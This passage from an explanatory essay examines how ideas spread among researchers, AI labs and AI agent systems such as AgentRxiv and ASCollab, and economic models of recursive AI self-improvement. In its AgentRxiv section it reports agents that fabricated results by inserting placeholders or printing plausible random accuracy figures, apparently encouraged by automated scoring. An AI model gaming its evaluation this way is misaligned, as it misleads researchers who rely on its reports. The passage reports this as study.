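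Su doesn't consider 186 a major breakthrough, since it uses the same family of weights as before, and he expected others to beat it soon. By October, *Clusters of primes revisited* (Lewulis, 2026) listed several more preprints claiming improvements. The approach is known to be unable to get below 6, even assuming a strong unproved conjecture, so getting to 2 requires something new.

The 2026 results show how quickly an idea can now spread and how much people duplicate one another's work when they all work on the same problem. Stadlmann, Su and a third mathematician, Hanxin Zhang, each arrived at 240, and OpenAI and Anthropic both arrived at 188. Agrawal and colleagues' model allows for this kind of duplication. According to Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions*, Tao was relieved that Stadlmann had published before the problem was "contaminated", and he feared for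 the future of his discipline.

Lewulis found another combination that had been available for years. Maynard had used a simple family of functions to show how the bounds behave for very long runs of primes. Lewulis multiplied these functions by a polynomial and used them for short runs. For three primes, Polymath's bound was 398,130, and Stadlmann had lowered it to 396,504. Lewulis lowered it to 31,140, with some help from AI models, and another preprint reported 20,370 at about the same time.

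In Zhang's case the missing piece had been public for six years, and in Lewulis's for more than a decade. Everyone in the field could read the papers, and the experts knew each other's work well, so more connections between researchers wouldn't have helped much. Someone had to see which of the available pieces were worth combining, as we would expect from Agrawal and colleagues' model. But these cases are a few steps in one famous problem, and the overlooked ideas we hear about are always ones that eventually worked.

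### Large fields and distant teams

Large datasets avoid that selection, but they measure breakthroughs less directly. Johan Chu and James Evans, in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a field publishes more papers, citations go disproportionately to papers that are already highly cited, and the list of most-cited papers changes more slowly, with new papers rarely joining it. Chu and Evans suggest that researchers faced with too many papers rely on the ones they already know, so even good new ideas struggle to get attention.

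This is the spread-and-diversity problem at the scale of a whole field, but a stable list of leading papers may also mean that a field has found solid foundations and is building on them. The transformer paper's citation count, for example, would stay high for years whether or not researchers were overlooking something better. Nobody assigned fields to be large or small, so other differences between them may also explain part of the pattern.

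In *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas* (2023), Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu used 20 million papers and 4 million patents to compare teams working in one place with teams spread over several cities. Remote teams were less likely to produce disruptive work. Their members tended to share technical tasks, such as analysing data, and less often conceived the research together. A connection that lets researchers share finished results may not let them share half-formed ideas, which is roughly the difference between copying and collaborating in Akçakır and colleagues' model.

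"Disruptive" here has a specific meaning. A common form of the index is

D = (a − b)/(a + b + c)

For a given paper, a is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only its references. The score is close to 1 when later papers cite the paper instead of its references, and below zero when they cite them together.

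The index is sensitive to citation habits. Suppose a is 60 and b and c are 20 each, which gives a score of 0.4. If reference lists get longer and half of those 60 later papers also cite one of the older works, a falls to 30, b rises to 50, and the score drops to −0.2, though the original discovery hasn't changed. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) argue that lengthening reference lists bias the index in this way. Holst and colleagues (2024) found missing references in the data behind a well-known claim that science is becoming less disruptive. When a paper's references are missing, b and c are both zero and the paper gets a perfect score, and these gaps are more common among older papers.

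These criticisms most weaken claims about decline over time. Lin, Frey and Wu's comparison is more reliable where it compares remote and local teams from the same field and year, although it would still mislead if the papers citing remote teams' work have longer reference lists. Chu and Evans's finding about the most-cited papers doesn't depend on the index. But citation data don't record how long a problem had been open before someone solved it, so a forecaster can't use them to determine whether a better-connected field would have solved it sooner.

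## How ideas travel in AI research, among laboratories and among AI agents

Citation data also miss unpublished work, and the leading AI companies now keep much of their best research private. Experiments on connected groups are a guide to AI research only if one laboratory's results still reach the others.

Preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before peer review, are the quickest public channel. Axiom Math, for example, built on Stadlmann's prime-gap paper within three days. Some companies also release a model's code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with enough computing power can run the model and adapt it, but the weights don't show what data the developers used or which ideas they tried and dropped. That knowledge mostly spreads when staff change jobs. All eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper had left Google by the end of 2023,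 most of them to start or join other AI companies.

Leading AI laboratories now publish less about how they build their models. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues described the transformer in enough detail for others to build one. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and design, its training data and method, and the computing power used. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons.

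Secrecy hurts recombination more when the secrets are split among more groups. Suppose a field has 40 ideas, which form 780 pairs. If 20 ideas are public and two companies have 10 secret ideas each, nobody can try the 100 pairs that combine a secret from each company, but at least one company can try each of the other 680. If ten companies have four secret ideas each and nothing is public, each company can try only its own six pairs, which leaves 720 pairs that nobody can try.

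Secrecy could also help by keeping laboratories from all following the same lead, as separation helped the partly connected groups in Derex and Boyd's remedy game. But secrecy doesn't guarantee variety, since OpenAI and Anthropic both arrived at 188 on the prime-gap problem.

### The four-month lag

Capabilities still spread quickly. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, four months equals just under five points, or roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

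Followers can catch up in several ways, and the lag doesn't show which they used. OpenAI previewed o1, the first of the reasoning models, in September 2024 and said little about its training beyond the use of reinforcement learning. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model, with a paper on its method. DeepSeek's researchers could have worked from published papers, from knowing only that the approach worked, or from experiments begun before o1 appeared. Followers can also train on a closed model's answers and gain some of its skill without learning how the developer produced it. And because computation keeps getting cheaper, a company can reach an older model's level for less money even without new ideas.

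These explanations lead to different forecasts. If followers learn from the leaders' papers, more secrecy should lengthen the lag and slow the field. If they rediscover the same methods independently, the lag would stay short whatever the leaders published, and links between laboratories would matter little. A single average lag can't distinguish these explanations, but comparing how fast rivals adopt published methods with how fast they match unpublished ones might. The lag is also measured from a closed model's release, so it excludes any months when the developer was already using the model internally.

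### AgentRxiv, an archive for AI agents

Communication is easier to study among AI agents, because an experimenter can switch it on and off. *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) introduces an online archive for papers that AI agents write. Each "laboratory" is a group of language-model agents with roles such as PhD student, postdoc, engineer and professor. The agents read earlier papers, agree on a plan, write and run code for an experiment, and write up the results. They upload the paper, and every other laboratory can find it immediately.

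The archive's search tool turns each paper and each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then ranks the papers by cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · p)/(|q| |p|)

Here q is the query's list and p is the paper's. The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and the agent gets the highest-scoring papers. This is efficient, but it mostly shows the agent work close to its query. Distant ideas rank low, even though they might make more valuable combinations.

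Schmidgall and Moor told the agents to improve the score of a small model, GPT-4o mini, on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model started at 70.2%. The agents could change the prompts and the way the model reasoned, but they didn't retrain it. Before writing each paper, the agents read five papers from the archive and five from the ordinary preprint literature.

| Set-up | Papers written | Best score |
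|---|---|---|
| One laboratory, no archive | 40 | 73.8% |
| One laboratory with the archive | 40 | 78.2% |
| Three laboratories sharing the archive | 120 | 79.8% |

The technique that reached 78.2% has the model work through each problem in several ways and combine the answers based on its confidence in each. Schmidgall and Moor say the best discoveries are mostly variations on existing methods.

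The rise from 73.8% to 78.2% mainly shows that a laboratory does better when it can consult its own earlier papers, which the archive made possible. Both rows describe a single laboratory, so they aren't strong evidence that sharing between laboratories helps. Without the archive, the laboratory's scores barely improved after its first ten papers.

A fairer test of connection compares three laboratories that share with three that don't. The connected laboratories averaged 78.7%, while three further runs of a single laboratory averaged 77.4%. The difference is six or seven problems out of 500, and with only three runs on each side it could easily be due to chance.

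Connecting the laboratories had a larger effect on speed. The three laboratories reached 76.2% after seven papers, while the single laboratory took 23. If the seven are papers per laboratory, the group had written 21 in total, so it did about the same amount of work in a third of the time. The extra laboratories added much less later on. The full run cost $279.60, compared with $92.00 for one laboratory, and the best score was only 1.6 points higher. Schmidgall and Moor attribute part of the waste to laboratories running similar experiments before they could see each other's results. Tools that prevent this duplication would be part of what the economist Phil Trammell calls parallelization technology.

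Some of the gain is probably luck, because the best technique was chosen by its score on the same 500 problems used to measure the gain. The improvement partly carried over to three other tests, in science, general knowledge and medicine, where the technique raised GPT-4o mini's scores by 2.5 to 7.7 points. But averaged over five models, the gain on MATH-500 was only one point.

The agents also made up results, some of which appeared in their papers. When a program crashed, the repair tool sometimes replaced the part that mattered with a placeholder, or made the program print random but plausible accuracy figures. Schmidgall and Moor suspect that the automatic scoring of drafts encouraged this, because it probably favoured papers with better results. They checked the code and output by hand before reporting any accuracy figures.

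Without such checks, a shared archive would spread invented results to every laboratory that searched it. This is worse than the danger in Zollman's model, where misleading results arise by chance and more trials make them less likely, because more trials don't help if the agents make up the numbers.

### ASCollab and Clarus

In *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2025) gave agents a more open-ended task. Their system, ASCollab, had 16 agents look for new findings in public data on kidney cancer, pancreatic cancer and a type of lymphoma. In each of 40 rounds, every agent chose its own question, could invite others to help, and submitted a report with its code. Two other agents reviewed each report, a separate agent ranked related reports against each other, and the top half went into a shared archive. Agents found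 partners through a registry of each agent's expertise, accepted papers and citations, so the pattern of collaboration changed over time.

Liu and colleagues also ran the same agents with the same budget but without the registry or the archive. These agents could still consult their own past work, so the comparison tests the effect of connecting agents better than AgentRxiv's single laboratory does. A cancer expert rated the 25 top-ranked findings from each version and judged the connected agents' findings more novel and better supported. Nearly half of the isolated agents' findings overlapped substantially, so Liu and colleagues had to filter out duplicates to get 25 different ones. The connected agents' top 25 contained no duplicates.

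In one case, an agent extended another agent's finding about two genes in kidney cancer into a broader explanation of how the tumour cells avoid a form of cell death. Other researchers independently published part of the same explanation after the model's training cut-off. This is encouraging, but it is one selected example, and no laboratory has tested the new findings. The ratings also depend on one expert's judgment, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is subjective.

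Links between agents increased the variety of results in ASCollab but reduced it in Lazer and Friedman's simulations, probably because the simulated agents could only copy. ASCollab's reviewers scored originality and could search the archive, so an agent that saw a finding in the archive had a reason to build on it or look for something else. AgentRxiv's laboratories all had to raise the same score, which rewards copying.

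*Clarus* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much larger network, in which AI agents, people and whole laboratories who don't know each other could work on shared projects. The network would record who did what, audit each piece of work, divide the credit and give each participant a reputation. So far it has one case study, in which eight agents wrote a paper about a benchmark for AI agent software. During the experiments, an auditing agent scored one task zero because the evidence for its data was inadequate, and the system replanned that phase before any agent wrote up the results. AgentRxiv lacked this kind of check, though the Clarus system approved its own repair plan because its operators had set it to do so automatically.

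The case study shows that Clarus can run a project from start to finish. Guo and colleagues didn't test whether it produces better or faster research than other methods, and its link to laboratory equipment is only a mock-up. One proposed version of the reputation score might also do harm by concentrating attention on a few participants, because an agent's score would rise when other reputable agents work with it. Chu and Evans describe a similar pattern in large fields, where researchers keep citing the papers they already know.

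### Copies of the same model

ASCollab's isolated agents all ran on GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues gave them different expertise and attitudes to risk, but the agents still converged on a narrow set of genes over time. Copies of one model have the same training, so they tend to produce the same ideas from the same data.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. If n agents each pick one idea at random from M equally likely ones, the expected number of different ideas is

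M·(1 − (1 − 1/M)ⁿ)

If 1,000 ideas are likely, 100 agents come up with about 95 different ones, and 1,000 agents come up with about 632. If the model's tendencies limit the likely ideas to 50, 100 agents come up with about 43 and 1,000 agents come up with all 50, so ten times as many agents add only seven ideas.

This weakens the case for keeping agents apart. Isolation protects variety among people because they start with different knowledge and opinions. Copies of a model differ much less, so they may need to see each other's work to avoid repeating it. Using models from several companies might also help, although Claude and OpenAI's model had similar failings in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment.

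### A model in which automation shortens the reach of research

Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, turn the worry about AI and originality into an economic model. Companies in it choose how far apart the ideas are that they try to combine. Joining physics with economics, for example, covers a long distance. In the version of 31 March 2026, a combination at distance d succeeds with probability e^(−βd/λ) and is worth d^η if it does. β sets how quickly distance makes success less likely, λ is the power of AI in research, and η is between 0 and 1. Distant combinations are therefore riskier but more valuable. The expected value is highest where η/d = β/λ, which gives

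d* = ηλ/β

So the best distance is proportional to λ, for which the March version uses this formula:

λ = m^φ · α^κ · (1 − α)^(1−κ)

Here m is AI's productivity, α is the share of research tasks that AI does, and φ and κ are constants between 0 and 1. The table shows λ when κ is 0.6 and m^φ is 1.

| Share of tasks done by AI (α) | AI's power in research (λ) |
|---|---|
| close to 0% | close to 0 |
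| 20% | 0.35 |
| 60% | 0.51 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 99% | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0 |

With full automation, λ is zero, so the best distance between ideas is also zero, and companies combine only ideas that are practically the same. The March version presents this as one of its main results and warns that fully automated research would undermine the creation of knowledge.

But the result comes directly from the factor (1 − α)^(1−κ), which is zero whenever people do none of the work, however good the AI is. Bazzichi and colleagues include this factor because AI may steer research towards well-explored topics with plenty of data, which they call the streetlight effect, and because companies that use similar AI tools may duplicate each other's work. Both are plausible reasons for λ to fall as automation increases, but neither implies that it falls to zero.

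The formula also goes wrong when AI's share of the work approaches zero. The best distance then approaches zero too, which would mean that people working without AI can't combine distant ideas either. The paper's introduction has a counterexample. In the 1990s, scientists used image-sharpening algorithms to correct the Hubble telescope's blurred pictures, and doctors later adopted those algorithms.

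A revised version from October 2026 drops the formula. In it, people have some ability to combine distant ideas without AI, and AI adds to that ability. The best distance still rises at first and then falls in most of the simulations, but for a different reason. Automation makes research cheaper, so more companies enter. A company that joins two distant fields opens up many easier combinations for its rivals, who may then replace its product before it has earned much. Companies respond by choosing safer combinations of closer ideas.

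In the main simulation, distance peaks when AI does about 80% of research tasks, but knowledge grows even faster with further automation because discoveries become more frequent. With other settings, distance peaks at about 25% automation, and knowledge grows fastest at about 70%, after which more automation slows its growth. If distant discoveries open up no extra opportunities for rivals, distance doesn't fall at all. Bazzichi and colleagues chose these settings as illustrations, so the percentages aren't forecasts.

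This version is more relevant to AI companies, which do compete to replace each other's models. It also gives another argument for secrecy, since it favours distant combinations when an innovator can keep its lead for longer. It applies less to the agents inside one company, because the company keeps the benefit whichever agent makes the discovery.

Other assumptions can reverse the order of events. According to Bazzichi and colleagues, Joshua Gans's 2025 model of AI-assisted research predicts that modest AI encourages incremental work, while more capable AI encourages exploration.

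### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

The best evidence so far is a 2026 study in *Nature* by Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, which Bazzichi and colleagues cite. It covers about 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI adoption was associated with a range of topics about 5% narrower, and scientists engaging 22% less with one another's work.

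A 5% narrowing is small next to a threefold difference in output, though AI didn't necessarily cause either one. Scientists who adopt AI tend to work in data-rich fields, and productive scientists may be quicker to adopt it. Most of the papers also predate AI agents, when scientists used machine learning mainly to analyse data. Agents that choose their own questions could narrow research much more, or much less.

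The March version of *Bridging Distant Ideas* relied partly on a 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers about AI in a materials laboratory. MIT, where he had been a student, said in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings. The revised version of *Bridging Distant Ideas* no longer cites it. Bazzichi and colleagues also cite studies of drug companies, in which AI helped most with drugs of medium novelty and in companies that knew the field well enough to reject AI's false leads. This suggests that AI helps researchers search moderately beyond what they already know, as long as someone can judge the results.

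*The Variance Paradox* (2025) argues that AI can make research less diverse overall but more novel, because generative AI translates knowledge between fields and lets researchers combine ideas that used to be too far apart. It points out that high-impact research often connects separate fields, but that pattern comes from human research and doesn't show that AI makes such connections more often.

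OpenAI's October mathematics results suggest that a search can also widen when each attempt takes little effort, since its model tried far more open problems than any group of mathematicians would have had time for. But people had set the range of topics by posing those problems.

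## Whether feedback outruns rising difficulty: the growth models

When AI agents do AI research, every improvement to the models also improves the researchers, who can then improve the models again. But improvements also get harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues showed in several fields. Economists put both effects into a single equation, which reduces much of the argument to a disagreement about the values of a few numbers.

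### The research equation

Let A be the quality of AI algorithms. Economists usually measure it by how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of capability, so A doubles when the same result takes half the compute. Let S be research effort, and c a constant. Then:

growth rate of A = c · S^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ allows for duplicated work, as it does in Agrawal and colleagues' model. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β describes how quickly research gets harder. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, A's growth rate falls by about 30% each time A doubles.

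*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, takes this equation from a 1995 model of innovation by Charles Jones. When people do all the research, better algorithms don't create more researchers, so growth stays steady only if companies keep adding staff, as the chip industry did.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so S is proportional to A:

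growth rate of A = constant · A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, that factor is 0.933, so each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes one unit of time, all the doublings together take 1 + 0.933 + 0.933² + … = 1/(1 − 0.933), or about 15 units. Infinitely many doublings fit into that period, so the growth is hyperbolic. With λ = 0.4, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last. A still rises without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

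The table shows how much better algorithms become if β is 0.5 and they start out improving at a rate of threefold a year.

| Years after automation | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2x | 3x | 2.8x |
| 3 | 55x | 27x | 17x |
| 5 | 2,900x | 243x | 80x |
| 8 | 1.5 billion x | 6,561x | 550x |

In the left-hand column, A reaches infinity after just over nine years, but after one year the explosion is only 13% ahead of the slowdown. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from threefold to tenfold a year, so nobody could tell the two apart that early from the pace of progress.

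*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point using a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use. It compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. Above 1, the effect of an improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 it fades. The number could pass 1 before anyone noticed an acceleration, and progress could be very fast with the number below 1. In the equation above, a larger c speeds everything up without changing whether λ exceeds β, so rapid progress is weak evidence of an explosion.

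### What past growth rates reveal

Forecasters can estimate the ratio λ/β without knowing either exponent. If A has grown at a steady rate, rising effort must have exactly offset rising difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of S equals β times the growth rate of A. This gives:

λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of S

For chips, density grew at a continuous rate of about 35% a year and research effort at about 7%, a ratio of about 5. With a ratio that high, chip research would accelerate strongly if better chips provided the research effort. Falling research productivity shows only that β is above zero, which doesn't rule out an explosion.

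The ratio doesn't determine the timing, though, which depends on the difference between λ and β. The ratio is 1.2 both when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5 and when λ is 0.12 and β is 0.1. But the infinite series of doublings takes about 15 times as long as the first doubling in the first case and about 73 times as long in the second.

### Feedback between sectors

AI could also speed up chip design, other technology and the production of ordinary goods, all of which help AI research in turn. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these links. In the model, better technology in one sector helps research in the others, and higher output pays for more research.

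*Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, a set of slides by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), presents an earlier version of the model. It defines AI labour as software quality times the number of chips times the quality of each chip. Suppose AI labour grows by 10%. If AI does a share f of the research tasks in some field, effective research effort there grows by f × 10%. The field's technology eventually improves by f·r × 10%, where r is the field's own ratio λ/β. Better software, better chips and the extra output that pays for more chips all add to AI labour. If together they raise it by more than 10%, the next round is larger than the last and growth explodes.

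With their estimates of r, the condition is

f(software) + 5·f(chips) + 0.5·f(other technology) + f(production) > 1

The 5 for chips comes from Moore's law. For technology in the wider economy, r is 0.32, but its weight rises to about 0.5 because higher output also pays for more capital. For software, the estimates were 0.825 from the chess program Stockfish and about 1.3 from other programs, and the model uses 1.

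So automating all software research alone puts the economy exactly on the threshold. Automating 5% of tasks in each of the other three sectors adds 0.05 × 6.5, or about 0.33, which takes the total well past it. In Davidson and colleagues' 2026 simulation, this combination produces a singularity within six years, meaning that growth in the model becomes infinite by then. Automating only 20% of chip research would also reach the threshold, as would automating about 13% of every sector.

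Even with Stockfish's software estimate of 0.825, the total is 1.15, so the software estimate matters less here than chips, which supply 0.25 of the 0.33 that the other sectors add. But the condition only determines whether growth eventually explodes. New chip factories take years to build, so feedback through chips may be strong in the long run but do little for AI progress in the next few years.

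Trammell and Korinek reach a compatible conclusion in a review of economic models. Fully automating production would dramatically raise growth under a wide range of assumptions. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough to bring it about.

### Tasks that still need people

The 5% figure also depends on how the model combines human and AI work. In the slides, effective labour is L^(1−f)·Z^f, where L is human labour, Z is AI labour and f is the share of tasks AI does. If AI does 5% of the tasks and Z grows a millionfold while L stays fixed, effective labour doubles. Each further millionfold increase doubles it again, without limit. That seems implausible if the other 95% of the tasks still need a person.

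*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) has a formula for the most research capacity that unlimited compute could provide while some tasks still need people:

ceiling = L/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of what people could do alone.

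| Share of tasks AI can do (α) | σ close to 0 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

If AI stays limited to 5% of a sector's research tasks, even unlimited AI labour adds at most about 11% to that sector's research when σ is 0.5. This is a serious problem for a forecast that depends on modest automation outside software. Davidson and colleagues found that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. The table shows why, since raising the automated share of tasks from 90% to 99% raises the ceiling at least tenfold. But their result then depends on AI quickly taking over the remaining tasks, and that assumption is much harder to defend than 5% automation.

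In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones models AI's effect on any field as a function of the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. We can't work out that share from a benchmark score. In AI research, the tasks most likely to remain for humans are those that Kirgis and colleagues' agents did badly, such as deciding which hypotheses deserve a proper test.

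### Trammell's objection

The equation puts no limit on how fast research can go, given enough researchers. With λ at 0.6, a trillion times as many researchers would make research about 16 million times as fast. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) thinks this is implausible, even if AI could do every task. He argues that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably several times over.

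He therefore limits effective research effort to whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them in parallel:

effective effort = min(S, P)

P is parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let researchers divide their work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. His example is Anthropic's software for running teams of agents, which lets a project make good use of more compute at once.

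One reason for the limit is that experiments have serial steps. If each experiment takes a week and the next one depends on its result, a laboratory gets 52 rounds a year, whether it has ten agents or ten million. More chips allow more experiments in each round, but only technical advances such as faster chips shorten the round. A laboratory also cannot avoid waiting by trying everything at once, because a model with 10 trillion parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings even if each parameter is a single bit.

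Researchers also have to coordinate. A million agents are useful only if they make different plans, learn from one another's results and combine their work. In AgentRxiv, the extra laboratories saved time early on but added much less later. But OpenAI's success with about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes suggests that the limit on how many agents can work together usefully is already high for a well-defined mathematical problem.

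Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, and agents can share code and experiment logs without years of training. This could raise P sharply once, when AI takes over the research. After that, raising P further is itself a research problem.

He distinguishes three cases by how fast P improves. The last column applies them to the earlier example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, assuming that P grows as a power of A and that the limit already binds in the last two cases.

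| How fast P improves | What happens | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort | Growth explodes, as in the standard model | P grows like A, and each doubling takes 7% less time |
| More slowly than effort, but faster than steady growth requires | Growth explodes more slowly | P grows like A^0.9, and each doubling takes 3% less time |
| Just fast enough for steady growth | Growth may be faster than before automation but doesn't keep accelerating | P grows like A^0.83, and each doubling takes the same time |

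The example is very sensitive to P. Reducing its exponent from 1 to 0.83 removes the explosion, and reducing it any further makes growth slow down.

Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past. If so, we can't tell from past data what happens when the number of researchers suddenly multiplies. An estimate of λ/β below 1 would still rule out an explosion from better algorithms alone, but an estimate above 1 would no longer be enough to show that one would happen.

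This limit applies to the number of researchers, but AI may also produce better ones. An agent that chooses the right experiment the first time needs fewer rounds. Trammell adds that AI agents won't leave to start rival companies, and that developers may eventually make them more varied than a human team, although copies of today's models are much less varied. So his argument is strongest against models in which automation helps mainly by adding researchers.

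### The experiment Trammell proposes

Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period. One candidate is the NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Researchers could see how many agents can work on the problem before they start to repeat each other's work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. Research also gets harder as the agents make progress, and without a time limit it would be hard to separate that effect from the falling returns to working in parallel.

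According to The Decoder, METR ran a related test in which six AI models worked independently on the speedrun, starting from a highly optimised record from March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000, and they made only small improvements. This tests how far one agent can get with a given budget, whereas Trammell asks how much a thousand agents can do together in a week.

The contest does show research getting harder. Its first 21 innovations brought an average speedup of about 14% each. The Decoder reports 82 steps and a 33-fold speedup in total, so if the two counts cover the same kind of step, the later steps averaged just over 1% each. METR estimated that a 1% speedup now takes a person about 16 hours, though it calls the estimate very uncertain. The contestants it interviewed spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

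### Whether experiments will run short of compute

AI researchers also need chips for their experiments. If a laboratory has a thousand times as many agents but no more chips to test their ideas on, it might go a thousand times faster or hardly any faster. The answer depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ. A standard formula is

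effort = (½·K^ρ + ½·E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the amount of thinking and E is the compute for experiments, both set to 1 at the start. If K rises to 1,000 and E stays the same, research effort rises by these amounts:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2 | 266x |
| 1 | 32x |
| 0.5 | 2x |
| close to 0 | almost none |

This is probably the largest disagreement in the argument that depends on a single number, and nobody has a good estimate of that number. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it in 2025 by studying how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of staff and compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they co-wrote, describes their findings as inconclusive.

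Companies use a lot of compute for experiments. About 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to work other than the final training of its products. This shows that experiments are valuable to OpenAI, but thinking might still be able to replace some of them.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that an AI researcher is worth running only if its ideas are better than those of the best human researchers, because chips are scarce and people already have more ideas than they can test. Compute therefore limits how much AI can add until it is better at predicting which experiments will work.

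That goes too far, because agents also write code, find bugs and make experiments run more efficiently. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The starting share may have been tiny, but OpenAI evidently thought the agents were worth some of the chips it could have used for experiments.

AI's research judgment is also improving. In Anthropic's own comparison, Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. The researchers it outperformed were not necessarily the best in the field.

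Better algorithms also let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. If A doubles, the same experiment needs half the compute. This helps less if useful experiments have to grow along with the newest models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest gains appear only at scale, which suggests that some experiments do have to grow.

Even with a compute bottleneck, AI research could grow about as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, which increases about 3.3-fold a year. That is close to research's recent pace, and it would keep AI on something like its existing exponential until companies could no longer afford to keep adding chips.

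### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop as it stands, using the ECI for capability. They multiply three quantities:

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms

If the product is above 1, AI progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

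They put the return to research, λ/β, at about 1, because algorithms, research staff and chips had all grown roughly threefold a year. They also found that doubling training compute raises a model's ECI by about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. To keep the loop going, a 4.5-point gain therefore has to double research effort, which works out at about 15% more effort for every ECI point.

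They estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent in February 2025. Studies at that time hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported working about four times as fast with Claude, and a fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2–4% per point. Faster engineers also don't speed up all of research, since much of the time is spent waiting for experiments.

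But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect has probably been rising. If the entire fourfold gain came in the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19%, above the threshold. The estimate is therefore reasonable evidence that the loop didn't sustain itself over the whole period, but much weaker evidence about the latest models.

The threshold is also uncertain. One estimate that counts every part of building a model puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and no other changes, the threshold drops to about 7%, and the feedback would already be strong enough.

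However, the tenfold figure doesn't fit well with the other numbers. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. Combined with a threefold gain in algorithms, that should raise the best ECI score by 16 to 18 points a year, fairly close to the 14 that Epoch AI measured. A tenfold gain in algorithms would imply about 25 points. Keeping the tenfold figure but lowering the ECI gain per doubling to match the 14 points raises the threshold back to about 13%. The result then depends mostly on how much each ECI point adds to research, the quantity with the worst data.

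Even a loop above the threshold might speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage a thousand times more efficient cuts total compute by just under half, and then progress stalls until AI can improve the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad ones that most jobs need. AI could get rapidly better at making models more efficient while improving slowly at work that is hard to check. This would bring forward milestones such as automated AI research much more than it would bring forward a machine that does nearly all paid work.

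In a July note for METR (2026), two of the researchers had described the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They didn't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Which numbers come from data

The models differ less in their mathematics than in how they fill in missing numbers.

| Quantity | What is known | Basis |
|---|---|---|
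| Growth of algorithm quality | About 3x to 10x a year | Measured, but training compute since 2024 is uncertain |
| Growth of research staff | About 2x to 3x a year | Measured from total headcount, which includes other staff |
| Growth of AI chips | About 3.3x a year | Measured |
| ECI gain from doubling training compute | About 4.5 points | Measured |
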